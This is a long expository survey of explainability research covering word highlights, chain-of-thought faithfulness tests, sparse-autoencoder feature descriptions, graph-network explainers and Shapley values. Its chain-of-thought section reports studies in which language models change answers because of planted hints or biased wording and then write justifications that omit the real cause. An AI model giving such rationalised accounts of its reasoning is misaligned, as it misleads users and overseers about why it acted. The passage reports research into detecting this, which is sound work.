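If the scores pick out what matters, the words left after reduction should be the important ones. In one example, a model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage about Nikola Tesla. It correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The sufficiency of "did" is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the entire question's sufficiency of zero.

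Feng and colleagues applied a version of the procedure that searches for even shorter remainders to three tasks: answering questions about passages (SQuAD), judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and answering questions about pictures (VQA). The remainders averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. People did much worse with these remainders. Their F1 on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on VQA fell from 76% to 41%. Of people shown a reduced SQuAD question beside one with randomly deleted words, 54% preferred the reduced one, so it seemed hardly more meaningful than a random remainder.

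Feng and colleagues removed words only from the question, so the model still had the whole passage or picture. A model that can guess the answer from the passage hardly needs the question, so the result may show how little the model relied on the question. Feng and colleagues also blame the models. One question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage gave different places for the Broncos and the Panthers. "Broncos" was the first word removed, and the model remained confident. A heatmap that gave "Broncos" a low score would accurately reflect the model and expose a serious fault in it.

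The attributions also changed abruptly during the reduction. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word at the second step to the least important at the third, after only the lowest-scoring word had been removed. Even if each heatmap is right about its own sentence, readers can infer little from it about a sentence that is one word shorter.

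Feng and colleagues partly fixed the models by training them to be uncertain about reduced inputs. The average length of a reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and accuracy on normal questions hardly changed. The models date from 2017, so the exact lengths don't apply to current systems. But their experiments still show that a good sufficiency score doesn't guarantee the words mean anything to a reader.

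### What highlighting leaves out

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heatmaps rest on an assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. Language often breaks it. Suppose a classifier gives "not good" a 0.90 probability of being negative, "not" alone 0.60, "good" alone 0.10 and an empty text 0.50. Removing "not" lowers the probability by 0.80, and removing "good" lowers it by 0.30. A heatmap would therefore show both words as evidence for "negative", although "good" by itself is strong evidence against it. Most of the effect belongs to the combination:

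(0.90 − 0.50) − (0.60 − 0.50) − (0.10 − 0.50) = 0.70

A highlight has no way to show this, because it can only mark "not" and "good" separately.

Highlighted words also leave out word order. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, and deleting words never changes the order of the rest. To test whether a model uses word order, a researcher has to rearrange the sentence.

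Other relations connect words that are far apart. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. The match between the two names matters, but a separate score for each occurrence can't show it. Some methods instead score pairs of words or pairs of longer phrases. But a review of 774 tokens, the average in ERASER, has 299,151 pairs of tokens, so a reader can look at only a few.

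A prediction may depend on facts that aren't in the text, and highlighted words can't show them. For example, the prediction that "The meeting is in Lyon" supports the claim "The meeting is in France" depends on the fact that Lyon is in France, which highlighting "Lyon" and "France" leaves out. Explanations written in sentences can state such facts, which *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) gives as a reason to prefer them.

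Readers also misjudge the scores that a highlight shows. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), people saw a text with its words highlighted by score, then rated how important a word had been to the model. Besides the score, their ratings depended on the length of the word and the sentence, and on how many examples they had already seen. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found several of the same effects in Wikipedia texts, even with random scores, and found that capital letters also affected the ratings.

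Highlighted words alone don't fully explain a prediction to some readers. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants saw a system that identifies fake reviews, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights" to explain why the words were relevant.

### Reasons written as sentences

A written note can state that "not" reverses "good", or that Lyon is in France. A language model can write the note after its answer, as an explanation, or before it, as a chain of thought (a series of written steps towards the answer). A highlight is limited to words that the model received, but a note can be about anything, including a reason that had no effect on the answer.

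Plausible sentences can also be faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness across language models, with another language model judging plausibility. It compared only a few models, however, and readers can't use a correlation across models to decide whether to believe a particular explanation.

Researchers can test a chain of thought by altering it, much as they delete words from an input. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the answer stops changing after the first sentence, the remaining sentences probably didn't produce it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists three related tests: inserting a mistake, rewording the steps, and replacing them with meaningless filler.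 If a model reaches the same answer from filler, it didn't need the reasoning.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) organises such tests around how information passes from the question to the answer. The reasoning should determine the answer (sufficiency) and contain everything in the prompt that affected the answer (completeness), and altering the reasoning should change the answer (necessity). The paper measures this by blocking parts of the model's attention so that the answer can depend only on the prompt or only on the reasoning. If the model gives the same answer from the prompt alone, it may have bypassed its reasoning.

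Researchers often test whether an explanation is complete by adding a hint to the input. They ask a question that the model answers correctly, then ask it again with a suggestion that a wrong answer is right. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint must have influenced it, and a complete explanation would mention the hint. The test is useful because researchers know one cause of the prediction, which they rarely do with real data.

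Models often don't mention the hint in their explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, while the models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers. In a number-sequence puzzle from *CRoS* (2026), a hint led seven models to change a correct 1 to 0, and most of them justified the 0 without mentioning the hint. In a calculation from the same paper, one model gave the hinted answer, 0.24609375, for 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, which is 0.234375. Its method looked correct, so a reader would have to check the arithmetic to find the error.

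The same thing can happen without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined 15 leading models and found that biases linked to a question's wording often seemed to determine the answer, and the reasoning seemed to be written to justify it. The pattern could also arise if the models recalled different facts for differently worded questions. The paper argues that several lines of evidence favour rationalisation over this explanation, but it didn't trace the process inside the models.

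*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes mathematical solutions in which a step is wrong but the final answer is correct, so the model must have corrected the error or recalled the answer without writing this down.

Written reasoning can still be useful. According to earlier work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. On easier questions, a model may keep writing long after its answer is fixed. Hint tests often use questions that the model can answer without written reasoning, so their results shouldn't be applied to long calculations that it can complete only in writing.

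### Would a different prompt change the answer?

A faithful explanation should help an observer predict a model's other answers, so one can test faithfulness this way instead of comparing the explanation with the model's hidden process. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) shows an observer a model's answer to a question, with or without the model's explanation, and asks the observer to predict the model's answer to a similar question. The paper argues that models' explanations of themselves do improve these predictions.

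Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, apply this idea to behaviour that nobody planted. They collect 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations, and use a language model to look for unexpected behaviour. An automated investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

The model Gemma-3-27B was describing a function that returns random whole numbers. It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the real range is 2 to 11, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, as expected if the names had misled the model.

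Karvonen and colleagues score only predictions about particular edits. They don't treat the investigator's written explanations as correct, because many probably miss part of the cause. An edit counts as having an effect if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change is at most 15 points. This makes the test objective, but it covers only behaviour, not the computation that produced it.

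Naturally occurring cases also seem harder than planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method for self-explanation that gained 35 percentage points in hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Most of their own experiments used models without a chain of thought. When they applied the procedure to reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the written reasoning.

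*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks the model itself to edit an input just enough to reverse its own answer. The explanation is faithful if the answer reverses. The paper separately measures how much the edited words overlap with human rationales, so it scores these explanations on both faithfulness and agreement with humans, as ERASER does for highlights.

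### Describing a model's internal features

Researchers also describe in words what happens inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model then reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "plural nouns". There can be millions of features, so researchers need an automatic way to check the descriptions.

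Detection scoring tests a description of a feature by giving it to a judge, usually another language model, and asking which passages in a set activate the feature. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives the judge ten passages that strongly activate the feature and fifteen random ones, and asks it to label each passage 1 if it activates the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A judge that always answered 1 would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 10/25 = 0.4.

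*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that in detection, the judge doesn't have to locate the word that activates the feature. A description can therefore score well if it identifies the right kind of passage but the wrong word. This makes detection more forgiving than simulation, where the scorer has to predict the feature's activity word by word. The equivalent for images is deciding whether a picture contains a cow without having to point to it.

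*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* requires that a check be able to refute an explanation. Detection meets this condition because a wrong description should lead the judge to the wrong passages. Its strictness depends on which inactive passages are used. If a feature responds only to tennis scores, the description "sport" will separate its passages from random ones almost perfectly, even though it is too broad.

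*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the test harder by adding passages in which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. It also draws the active passages from all levels of activity, since a description based on the strongest examples may not fit the weak ones. Two language models write descriptions, and each judges only the other's.

A good description may still fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that 101 features in one published set shared a description such as "plural nouns". Each could get a high detection score, even though the description wouldn't distinguish them. The paper suggests dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the description, which would turn 0.9 into about 0.009. The paper's preferred test is stricter. A judge sees one passage that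 activates the feature and one that activates a close neighbour, and has to rate the first as the better fit for the description. The neighbours are the features whose sets of active passages overlap most with the feature's own, measured by IoU with passages instead of pixels.

Even a description that passes this test shows only when a feature is active. It doesn't show how the feature affects the model's answer, just as matching a unit to "lamp" didn't show how an image network handles lamps. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help in practice by asking a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. They gave Claude the conversation and, in some runs, let it look up descriptions of the 15 most active features at up to 32 places in the text per request.

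The descriptions didn't improve its predictions. Two other tools that put internal activity into words didn't help either, and using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor gave the same result. All three tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into a model. When Karvonen and colleagues examined the tools' outputs, they almost always found both the concept that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. For one tool, such a statement appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

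## When is part of a graph an explanation?

An attribution can score the links between nodes in a graph directly, because the input includes them as edges. In a sentence, a highlight can mark "not" and "good", but not the link between them.

Nitrobenzene is a small example. Without its hydrogen atoms, which chemists' drawings usually omit, it has nine nodes: six carbon atoms in a ring, a nitrogen atom attached to one of them, and two oxygen atoms attached to the nitrogen. The edges are the nine bonds between these atoms. Each node has features, which are numbers that describe it. Here they record only the element.

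A graph neural network makes predictions by message passing. In each layer, every node receives a message from each neighbour, combines the messages and updates its own numbers. After one layer, the nitrogen's numbers reflect the two oxygens and the carbon next to it. After two layers, the carbon's numbers also reflect the oxygens. To label the whole molecule, for example as likely to cause mutations, the network combines the numbers of all the nodes. To label one node, such as a person in a social network, it uses that node's numbers.

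### Why the answer is usually a subgraph

The oxygens in nitrobenzene start with the same features as the oxygen in an alcohol, and only their neighbours distinguish them, so a chemist learns little from a high score for "oxygen". *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois et al., 2019) points out that an edge, too, may matter only because another path completes a cycle with it. Breaking any one bond in a carbon ring destroys the ring, so there is no natural way to divide the credit among its six bonds.

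An explanation of a graph prediction is usually a subgraph, meaning some of the nodes and the edges between them. Tortorella (2025) describes the explanation of a graph's label as one or more subgraphs that drive the prediction towards the correct class. The word "correct" is awkward because wrong predictions need explaining too.

### GNNExplainer, step by step

Nitrobenzene's nine bonds can be kept or dropped in 512 ways, and a graph with 100 edges has more than 10³⁰ such combinations. GNNExplainer, the method that Ying and colleagues introduced, avoids trying them all by learning a mask, much as Fong and Vedaldi did for images:

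1. Find the part of the graph that can affect the prediction. For a single node in a three-layer network, that is everything within three steps.
2. Give every edge a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 blocks its messages.
3. Give every feature a weight too, shared by all nodes.
4. Adjust the weights so that the prediction survives while few weights stay high.
5. Discard the edges with low weights. The rest is the explanation.

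In symbols, if Y is the predicted label and S is the subgraph with its selected features, the method looks for the S that maximises the mutual information

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the network is sure of the label. Since H(Y) doesn't depend on S, the search amounts to making the network as certain as possible when it sees only S. But a subgraph could also make the network certain of the wrong label. The version that Ying and colleagues run therefore fixes the label y and minimises

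−log P(y | S) + a × (sum of the weights) + b × (sum of the entropies of the weights)

The second term penalises size. Suppose an invented network gives nitrobenzene a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic (causing mutations), and gives 0.75 for the nitro group alone (the nitrogen and its two oxygens). With a = 0.05 and every kept edge at full weight, the first two terms add up to 0.11 + 0.45 = 0.56 for the whole molecule and 0.29 + 0.10 = 0.39 for the nitro group. The nitro group is the better explanation because its total is lower. With a = 0.01, the totals are 0.20 for the whole molecule and 0.31 for the nitro group, so the whole molecule is the better explanation.

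The last term penalises edge weights near 0.5. An edge with a weight of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, while one with a weight of 0.99 has only 0.06, so the search tends to either keep an edge or drop it.

A masked node feature, like a masked pixel, needs a replacement value. Setting it to zero would change almost nothing if its value were already near zero, even if the network relied on that value. Ying and colleagues instead draw the replacement from the values the feature takes across the nodes.

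When GNNExplainer explains one node's label, the result tends to be connected, because an edge with no path to the node can't affect its prediction. An explanation of a whole molecule may be in several separate pieces. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected piece when the explanation should be a functional group, a cluster of atoms with characteristic chemical behaviour. That makes the result easier to read, but it discards one of the groups if the network relied on two separate ones.

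### Removing the subgraph, or keeping only it

Researchers who work on graphs use the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores from text under the names Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. As *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines them, Fidelity+ is how far the prediction falls without the explanation, and should be high. Fidelity− is how far it falls with only the explanation left, and should be low. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) also reports the gap between them. If the invented network gives the carbon ring alone a probability of 0.20, the scores for nitrobenzene are:

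| Explanation | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nitro group | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| carbon ring | 0.15 | 0.70 | −0.55 |

Now add an amino group (a nitrogen with two hydrogens) on the other side of the ring, and suppose the network treats either group as a sign of mutagenicity. Removing just one group then barely lowers the prediction, the same problem as with the classifier that needed only the cow or the grass. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, objected to removal tests partly for this reason, according to Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*

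Removing part of a graph also produces unusual graphs. Cutting one bond in the carbon ring leaves two carbons each missing a bond, a pattern that may never have appeared in the network's training data. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same mismatch with the training data when a network trained on full graphs is applied to a fragment. *F-Fidelity* (2024) compares the problem to black patches in photographs.

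*Towards Robust Fidelity* revises the scores to delete a limited, randomly chosen portion of the edges, rather than the whole explanation, and average over many draws. This keeps the altered graphs closer to the originals. But if the network can recognise a group from most of its bonds, removing a few will barely change the prediction, and an important group may look unimportant.

### Finding the house

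Researchers can test an explanation without removing parts of the graph by building graphs in which the relevant part is known. Yang and Kim did this for images by pasting objects into scenes. Ying and colleagues started with a random graph of 300 nodes and attached 80 "houses" to it, each a square of four nodes with a fifth on top. They then added random edges as noise. The network had to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as not part of one.

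The explanation of a node's label should then pick out its house. Ying and colleagues counted the edges of the house as correct and scored each method by how well its edge weights separated them from the other edges. They did the same for cycles and grids attached to trees. GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate than the other methods on average, and up to 43.0% more accurate on the grids.

This test uses the localisation criterion again, with the house in place of the box around the cow. The planted pattern, or motif, defines the task ground truth exactly, which no hand-drawn box can do, but it doesn't establish what the network used. The test also gave GNNExplainer an advantage, because Ying and colleagues set its size limit to the size of the planted motif, which someone explaining a real prediction wouldn't know.

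### Right without the house

Faber and colleagues objected that a network can label every graph correctly without using the planted motif, in which case it is wrong to compare its explanation with the motif. Chaszczewicz recounts several ways this can happen.

A network that must tell houses from cycles needs to learn only one of them. *DT+GNN* (2022), which builds a graph network from decision trees so that people can read its rules, found that its network learned what a house is and treated cycles as "not houses". No part of the cycle led to the answer "cycle", so an explanation that doesn't highlight the cycle is correct, but the motif test counts it as a failure.

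A network may need only part of a motif. If the triangle at the top is enough to recognise a house, a faithful explanation leaves out the floor. A poorly trained network may not have learned the motif, and then scoring the explanation against the motif counts the network's mistake against the explainer.

The test can also err in the other direction, by giving high scores to methods that don't use the neural network. Choosing a node's nearest neighbours often finds much of its house. According to Chaszczewicz, *GraphFramEx* (2022) found that simple baselines such as PageRank, which ranks nodes by how easily a random walk reaches them, almost always beat the specialised explainers on the early synthetic datasets. PageRank doesn't use the neural network, so it is a baseline like pointing at the centre of a photograph.

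Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) support the objection with experiments in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*. They trained three kinds of graph network on four synthetic datasets, and all of the networks reached perfect accuracy. In one dataset, each graph contained either a house, which has six edges, or a five-node cycle, which has five, so graphs with a house always had one more edge. The extra edge raises the average number of edges per node (the average degree) from 2 to 2.08, so a network can separate the classes perfectly by average degree without recognising either shape.

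To see which rule each network had learned, Fontanesi and colleagues compared explanations with two answers: the planted motif, and the nodes with more than three edges, which push the average up. A score of 1 means that every relevant node outranks every other node, and 0.5 is what random scores achieve. With integrated gradients as the explainer, they found:

| Network | Agreement with the motif | Agreement with well-connected nodes |
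|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 |

GIN used the motifs, while GESN, whose message-passing weights stay at their random starting values, apparently used the average degree. A correct explanation of GESN would therefore have scored poorly on a test that compares explanations with the motifs. Fontanesi and colleagues found a similar pattern for GESN on two more of the four datasets.

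Fontanesi and colleagues group GC with GIN in their conclusion, but in their table GC fits the well-connected nodes better than it fits the motif. On the two other datasets, integrated gradients also gave GIN a perfect score for well-connected nodes. They attribute this to the method favouring such nodes when the features carry no information. They also inferred the rule from explanations alone. They could have tested it directly by adding an edge elsewhere in a graph with a cycle and checking whether GESN then classified the graph as "house".

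*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao, 2023) planted a shortcut in the training data by correlating the type of motif with the type of graph around it. A good explanation of a network trained on these graphs should reveal its reliance on the surroundings. PGExplainer, a method that trains a second network to select edges, still highlighted the motif, much as it did for a network trained without the shortcut. It would do well on a test that rewards highlighting the motif, even though the network relied on the surroundings, just as a map outlining the horse would do well on the photographs with source tags, even though the classifier relied on the tags.

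### Better benchmarks

Faber and colleagues built three synthetic datasets meant to avoid these problems, and no explainer mastered all three. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) later introduced GraphXAI, a library of datasets and scores, and ShapeGGen, a generator that can vary the size of the graphs, the motif and how alike connected nodes are. In its graphs, a node's label depends on how many motifs touch its immediate neighbourhood, so a method can't succeed just by finding one shape.

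GraphXAI measures accuracy by the overlap between the explanation and the correct answer, using the Jaccard index, which is another name for IoU. Where several answers are acceptable, it takes the best match:

accuracy = largest IoU between the explanation and any acceptable answer

This works for the molecule that has both a nitro and an amino group, because highlighting the ring and either group can get a full score. But it works only if the researchers have listed all the acceptable answers, and nobody had listed the average degree before Fontanesi and colleagues found it.

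Many explainers did badly on ShapeGGen's basic dataset, which contains house motifs and has more than 10,000 nodes. Unfaithfulness here measures how much the prediction changes when the network is given only the top-scored part of the graph, so lower is better.

| Explainer | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| random nodes | 0.148 | 0.579 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 |
| integrated gradients | 0.142 | 0.545 |
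| plain gradients | 0.193 | 0.392 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 |

SubgraphX, which searches for whole subgraphs, scored best on both measures, while GNNExplainer found the motifs less often than chance. Agarwal and colleagues also report that the explanations' unfaithfulness was about 60% lower for triangle motifs than for house-shaped ones.

ShapeGGen can't rule out all the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues described, although Agarwal and colleagues say their generator avoids them. It gives each node some features that correlate with its label (4 of 11 in the basic dataset). A network could therefore base part of its prediction on the node's own features, even though the test scores an explanation on whether it highlights the motifs.

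Later comparisons haven't settled which explainer to use. Chaszczewicz notes that gradient methods overtook SubgraphX on GraphXAI's three real datasets, that another survey found SubgraphX best on real data, and that a malware study favoured gradients. But *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found that removal scores and motif scores ranked explainers similarly on three datasets. That agreement is reassuring for those datasets, two of which are the planted houses and cycles, but it would fail wherever a network had learned another rule.

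### Functional groups and friendships

Subgraph explanations work best for molecules, because chemists already think in subgraphs. In MUTAG, a dataset of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, GNNExplainer picked out carbon rings and the nitro and amino groups, which earlier chemical research had linked to mutations. A chemist can name these groups, compare them with what is known and test a related molecule in the lab.

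Recognising a chemical group in an explanation doesn't prove that the network used it. *DT+GNN* argues that the nitro group can't be the right explanation in MUTAG because every molecule there has one. This doesn't apply to every collection called MUTAG. Agarwal and colleagues cut theirs to 1,768 molecules whose labels match the presence or absence of known harmful groups. In another GraphXAI dataset, of 12,000 molecules, the label is whether the molecule contains a benzene ring. That makes the dataset a clean test of an explainer, but highlighting the ring only restates the label and teaches a chemist nothing.

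Social networks have few such named parts. Ying and colleagues also explained labels for Reddit threads, in which nodes are users and edges are replies. In question-and-answer threads, GNNExplainer highlighted two or three users connected to many others. Ying and colleagues interpreted these users as experts answering questions. That interpretation makes sense, but they made it after seeing the result, and nobody had marked the experts in advance.

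Some graphs are even harder to interpret. GraphXAI includes a graph of 1,000 bank clients, with edges between clients whose accounts are similar. If an explanation of one client's credit rating consists of six other clients and the edges among them, neither the shape nor the names mean anything to a loan officer. The clients' features might help, for example if all six had missed payments. Similarly, in a citation network, a cluster of seven papers explains a predicted topic only to someone who knows the papers or can read their titles. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, makes the related point that true explanations are especially hard to collect for graphs because the inputs are so abstract.

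### Networks that supply their own explanation

Some graph networks produce an explanation as part of the prediction. One component, the extractor, selects a subgraph, and a second component predicts from that subgraph. Some text models work similarly, selecting words from a review and classifying it from those words alone. Both designs share a weakness, because the selection can carry a hidden code for the prediction.

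*GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which part of a graph predicts the label without explaining it. The graphs contain red and blue nodes, and the label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which don't affect the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node for "positive" and the green node for "negative". The second component can then predict the label from the selected node's colour. Accuracy is perfect, but the explanation is a node that looks the same in every graph. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the best possible accuracy in this way.

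Such an explanation can score well on both fidelity measures. For a negative graph, the network selects the green node and gives "negative" a probability of 1. If the green node is removed, the second component has no input and returns 0.5, so Fidelity+ is 0.5. If only the green node is kept, the red and blue counts are tied at zero. The extractor treats the tie as negative and selects the green node again, so Fidelity− is 0, the best possible score.

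Azzolin and colleagues trained accurate networks to give such irrelevant explanations, then measured how often each faithfulness score rejected them. The table gives the range of rejection rates across three network designs, as percentages. The MNISTsp graphs are made from handwritten digits and the SST2P graphs from sentences. In SST2P, the irrelevant explanation was a comma or a full stop.

| Dataset | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Swapping the rest of the graph | EST |
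|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 15–27 | 12–32 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| MNISTsp | 38–58 | 65–93 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 4–5 | 21–70 | 99 | 94–97 |
| SST2P | 9–44 | 8–51 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

On molecules, Fidelity+ missed about 95% of the explanations known to be false. Replacing everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph caught nearly all of them, but it caught almost none on the red and blue nodes. EST, the score Azzolin and colleagues propose, keeps the explanation and combines all these ways of changing the rest. It was the most reliable of the four, but it still missed about half of the false explanations on two datasets.

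Azzolin and colleagues report that irrelevant explanations can also arise in unmanipulated networks. Their benchmark covers only networks that produce their own explanations, so the rejection rates may not carry over to explainers applied to already trained networks. Researchers still judge those explainers mainly by fidelity. For example, *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) tests a new explainer on ten datasets, including MUTAG, and makes high fidelity its first research question.

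## What counts as an explanation when the data are a table?

A loan officer who cannot interpret an explanation made of six similar clients and the edges between them might prefer a list of the client's own details, such as income, debts and missed payments. Banks keep these details in tables, with one row per client and one column per detail. The columns are usually readable, but an explanation is harder to check than it is for an image, because a table contains no recognizable object, such as a cow, to look for.

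A localisation criterion needs a region, which a table doesn't have. In an image, the pixels that show a cow lie next to one another, but the order of a table's columns is arbitrary, so moving "income" from the first column to the ninth doesn't change what the table records about a client. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, consider localisation scores generally less meaningful for tables for this reason.

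Every applicant's row has an income, a debt and an age, even if the debt is zero, so an explanation can't just point to what is present. People can mark the cells that answer a factual question about a table, but nobody can mark the cells that made an applicant risky, because whether an income of $34,000 is risky depends on the applicant's debts and on what other applicants earn.

Pereira and colleagues instead tested explanations for faithfulness, for stability when the row changes slightly, and for complexity. They measure complexity as the entropy of the columns' shares of the total score, which is 0 if one column has all the credit and 0.69 if two columns share it equally. Their software offered one of the faithfulness tests only for images, so they reformatted each row as an image with one pixel per column. Across 32 datasets, explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the dataset,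 and not consistently on whether the models predicted correctly. None of these measures requires knowing which columns ought to matter. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues can compare scores with a known answer only because they build synthetic tables.

### Compared with whom?

Suppose an invented bank computes a score for each applicant, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

score = 2 × income − 2 × debt + 4 × years in current job − 6 × missed payments

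The bank approves a loan if the score is at least 60. One applicant earns $34,000, owes $8,000, has been in the same job for two years and has missed two payments. The score is 68 − 16 + 8 − 12 = 48, so the bank refuses the loan.

We can explain the refusal by comparing each of the applicant's values with an average and multiplying the difference by the column's weight. The result depends on whose average we use.

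| Column | This applicant | All applicants | Contribution | Applicants under 25 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 34 | 40 | −12 | 28 | +12 |
| Debt | 8 | 7 | −2 | 9 | +2 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | −12 | 1 | +4 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −6 | 2 | 0 |
| Bank's score | 48 | 80 | −32 | 30 | +18 |

The same income counts against the applicant in one comparison and for them in the other, and both sets of contributions add up correctly. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out that we must specify what a value should have been instead before it makes sense to ask how far that value is responsible for an output.

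### The Shapley value

Multiplying weights by differences works only because the bank's formula is a plain sum. In most models, the effect of one column depends on the others. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a game among its players, handles this by treating the columns as players:

1. Start with no columns known. The best guess at the prediction is its average over all rows.
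2. Reveal the row's values one column at a time, and credit each column with the change in the expected prediction.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the columns, and average each column's credits.

Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the columns in the set S are known, and let d be the number of columns. Then

score of column i = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

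where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the columns in S come before i. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. With 20 columns there are more than a million sets, so programs usually work from a sample of them or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

The formula leaves open what the model should receive for a column that isn't known yet. A text can lose a word, but as Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, put it, the variables of a table "can never take on meaningless values". Even zero means something when the column is income. The usual solution is to average over values the column might have had, and there are two main ways to do it:

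marginal: v(S) = average of f(this row's values for S, other columns from randomly chosen rows)

conditional: v(S) = average of f over the rows that match this row on S

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the columns are independent of one another.

Janzing and colleagues show the difference with two columns that are always equal and are each 1 half the time. Say that x₁ records whether an applicant owns a home and x₂ whether the applicant pays property tax. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores the tax. For an applicant with 1 in both columns, the expected predictions are:

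| Known columns | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. If we know that the applicant pays property tax, the marginal version still draws home ownership from all applicants, half of whom own a home, while the conditional version draws it only from those who pay the tax, all of whom own one.

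The columns can be revealed in two orders. In the marginal version, x₁ raises the expected prediction by 0.5 in either order and x₂ never changes it, so x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 0. In the conditional version, the column revealed first raises the expected prediction by 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each column scores (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

### Which version is right?

The marginal scores describe how the output would change if someone changed the program's inputs. Changing x₂ alone would have no effect. The conditional scores describe how much we can infer about the output from each value. Someone who learns only that the applicant pays property tax can correctly infer that the output is 1. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

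Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version by separating an applicant's real circumstances from the numbers typed into the program. Owning a home may lead to paying property tax, but only the inputs cause the program's output, and x₂ doesn't affect it. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, also argues from causality and calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound.

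*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a further weakness of conditional scores. Suppose half the applicants have a job, half own a home, the two are independent, and a model outputs 1 only for applicants with both. For an applicant with both, each column scores 0.375. Adding the property-tax column changes the conditional scores to 0.417 for the job and 0.167 each for the home and the tax. The job now appears two and a half times as important as the home, although the applicants and the model's outputs are the same.

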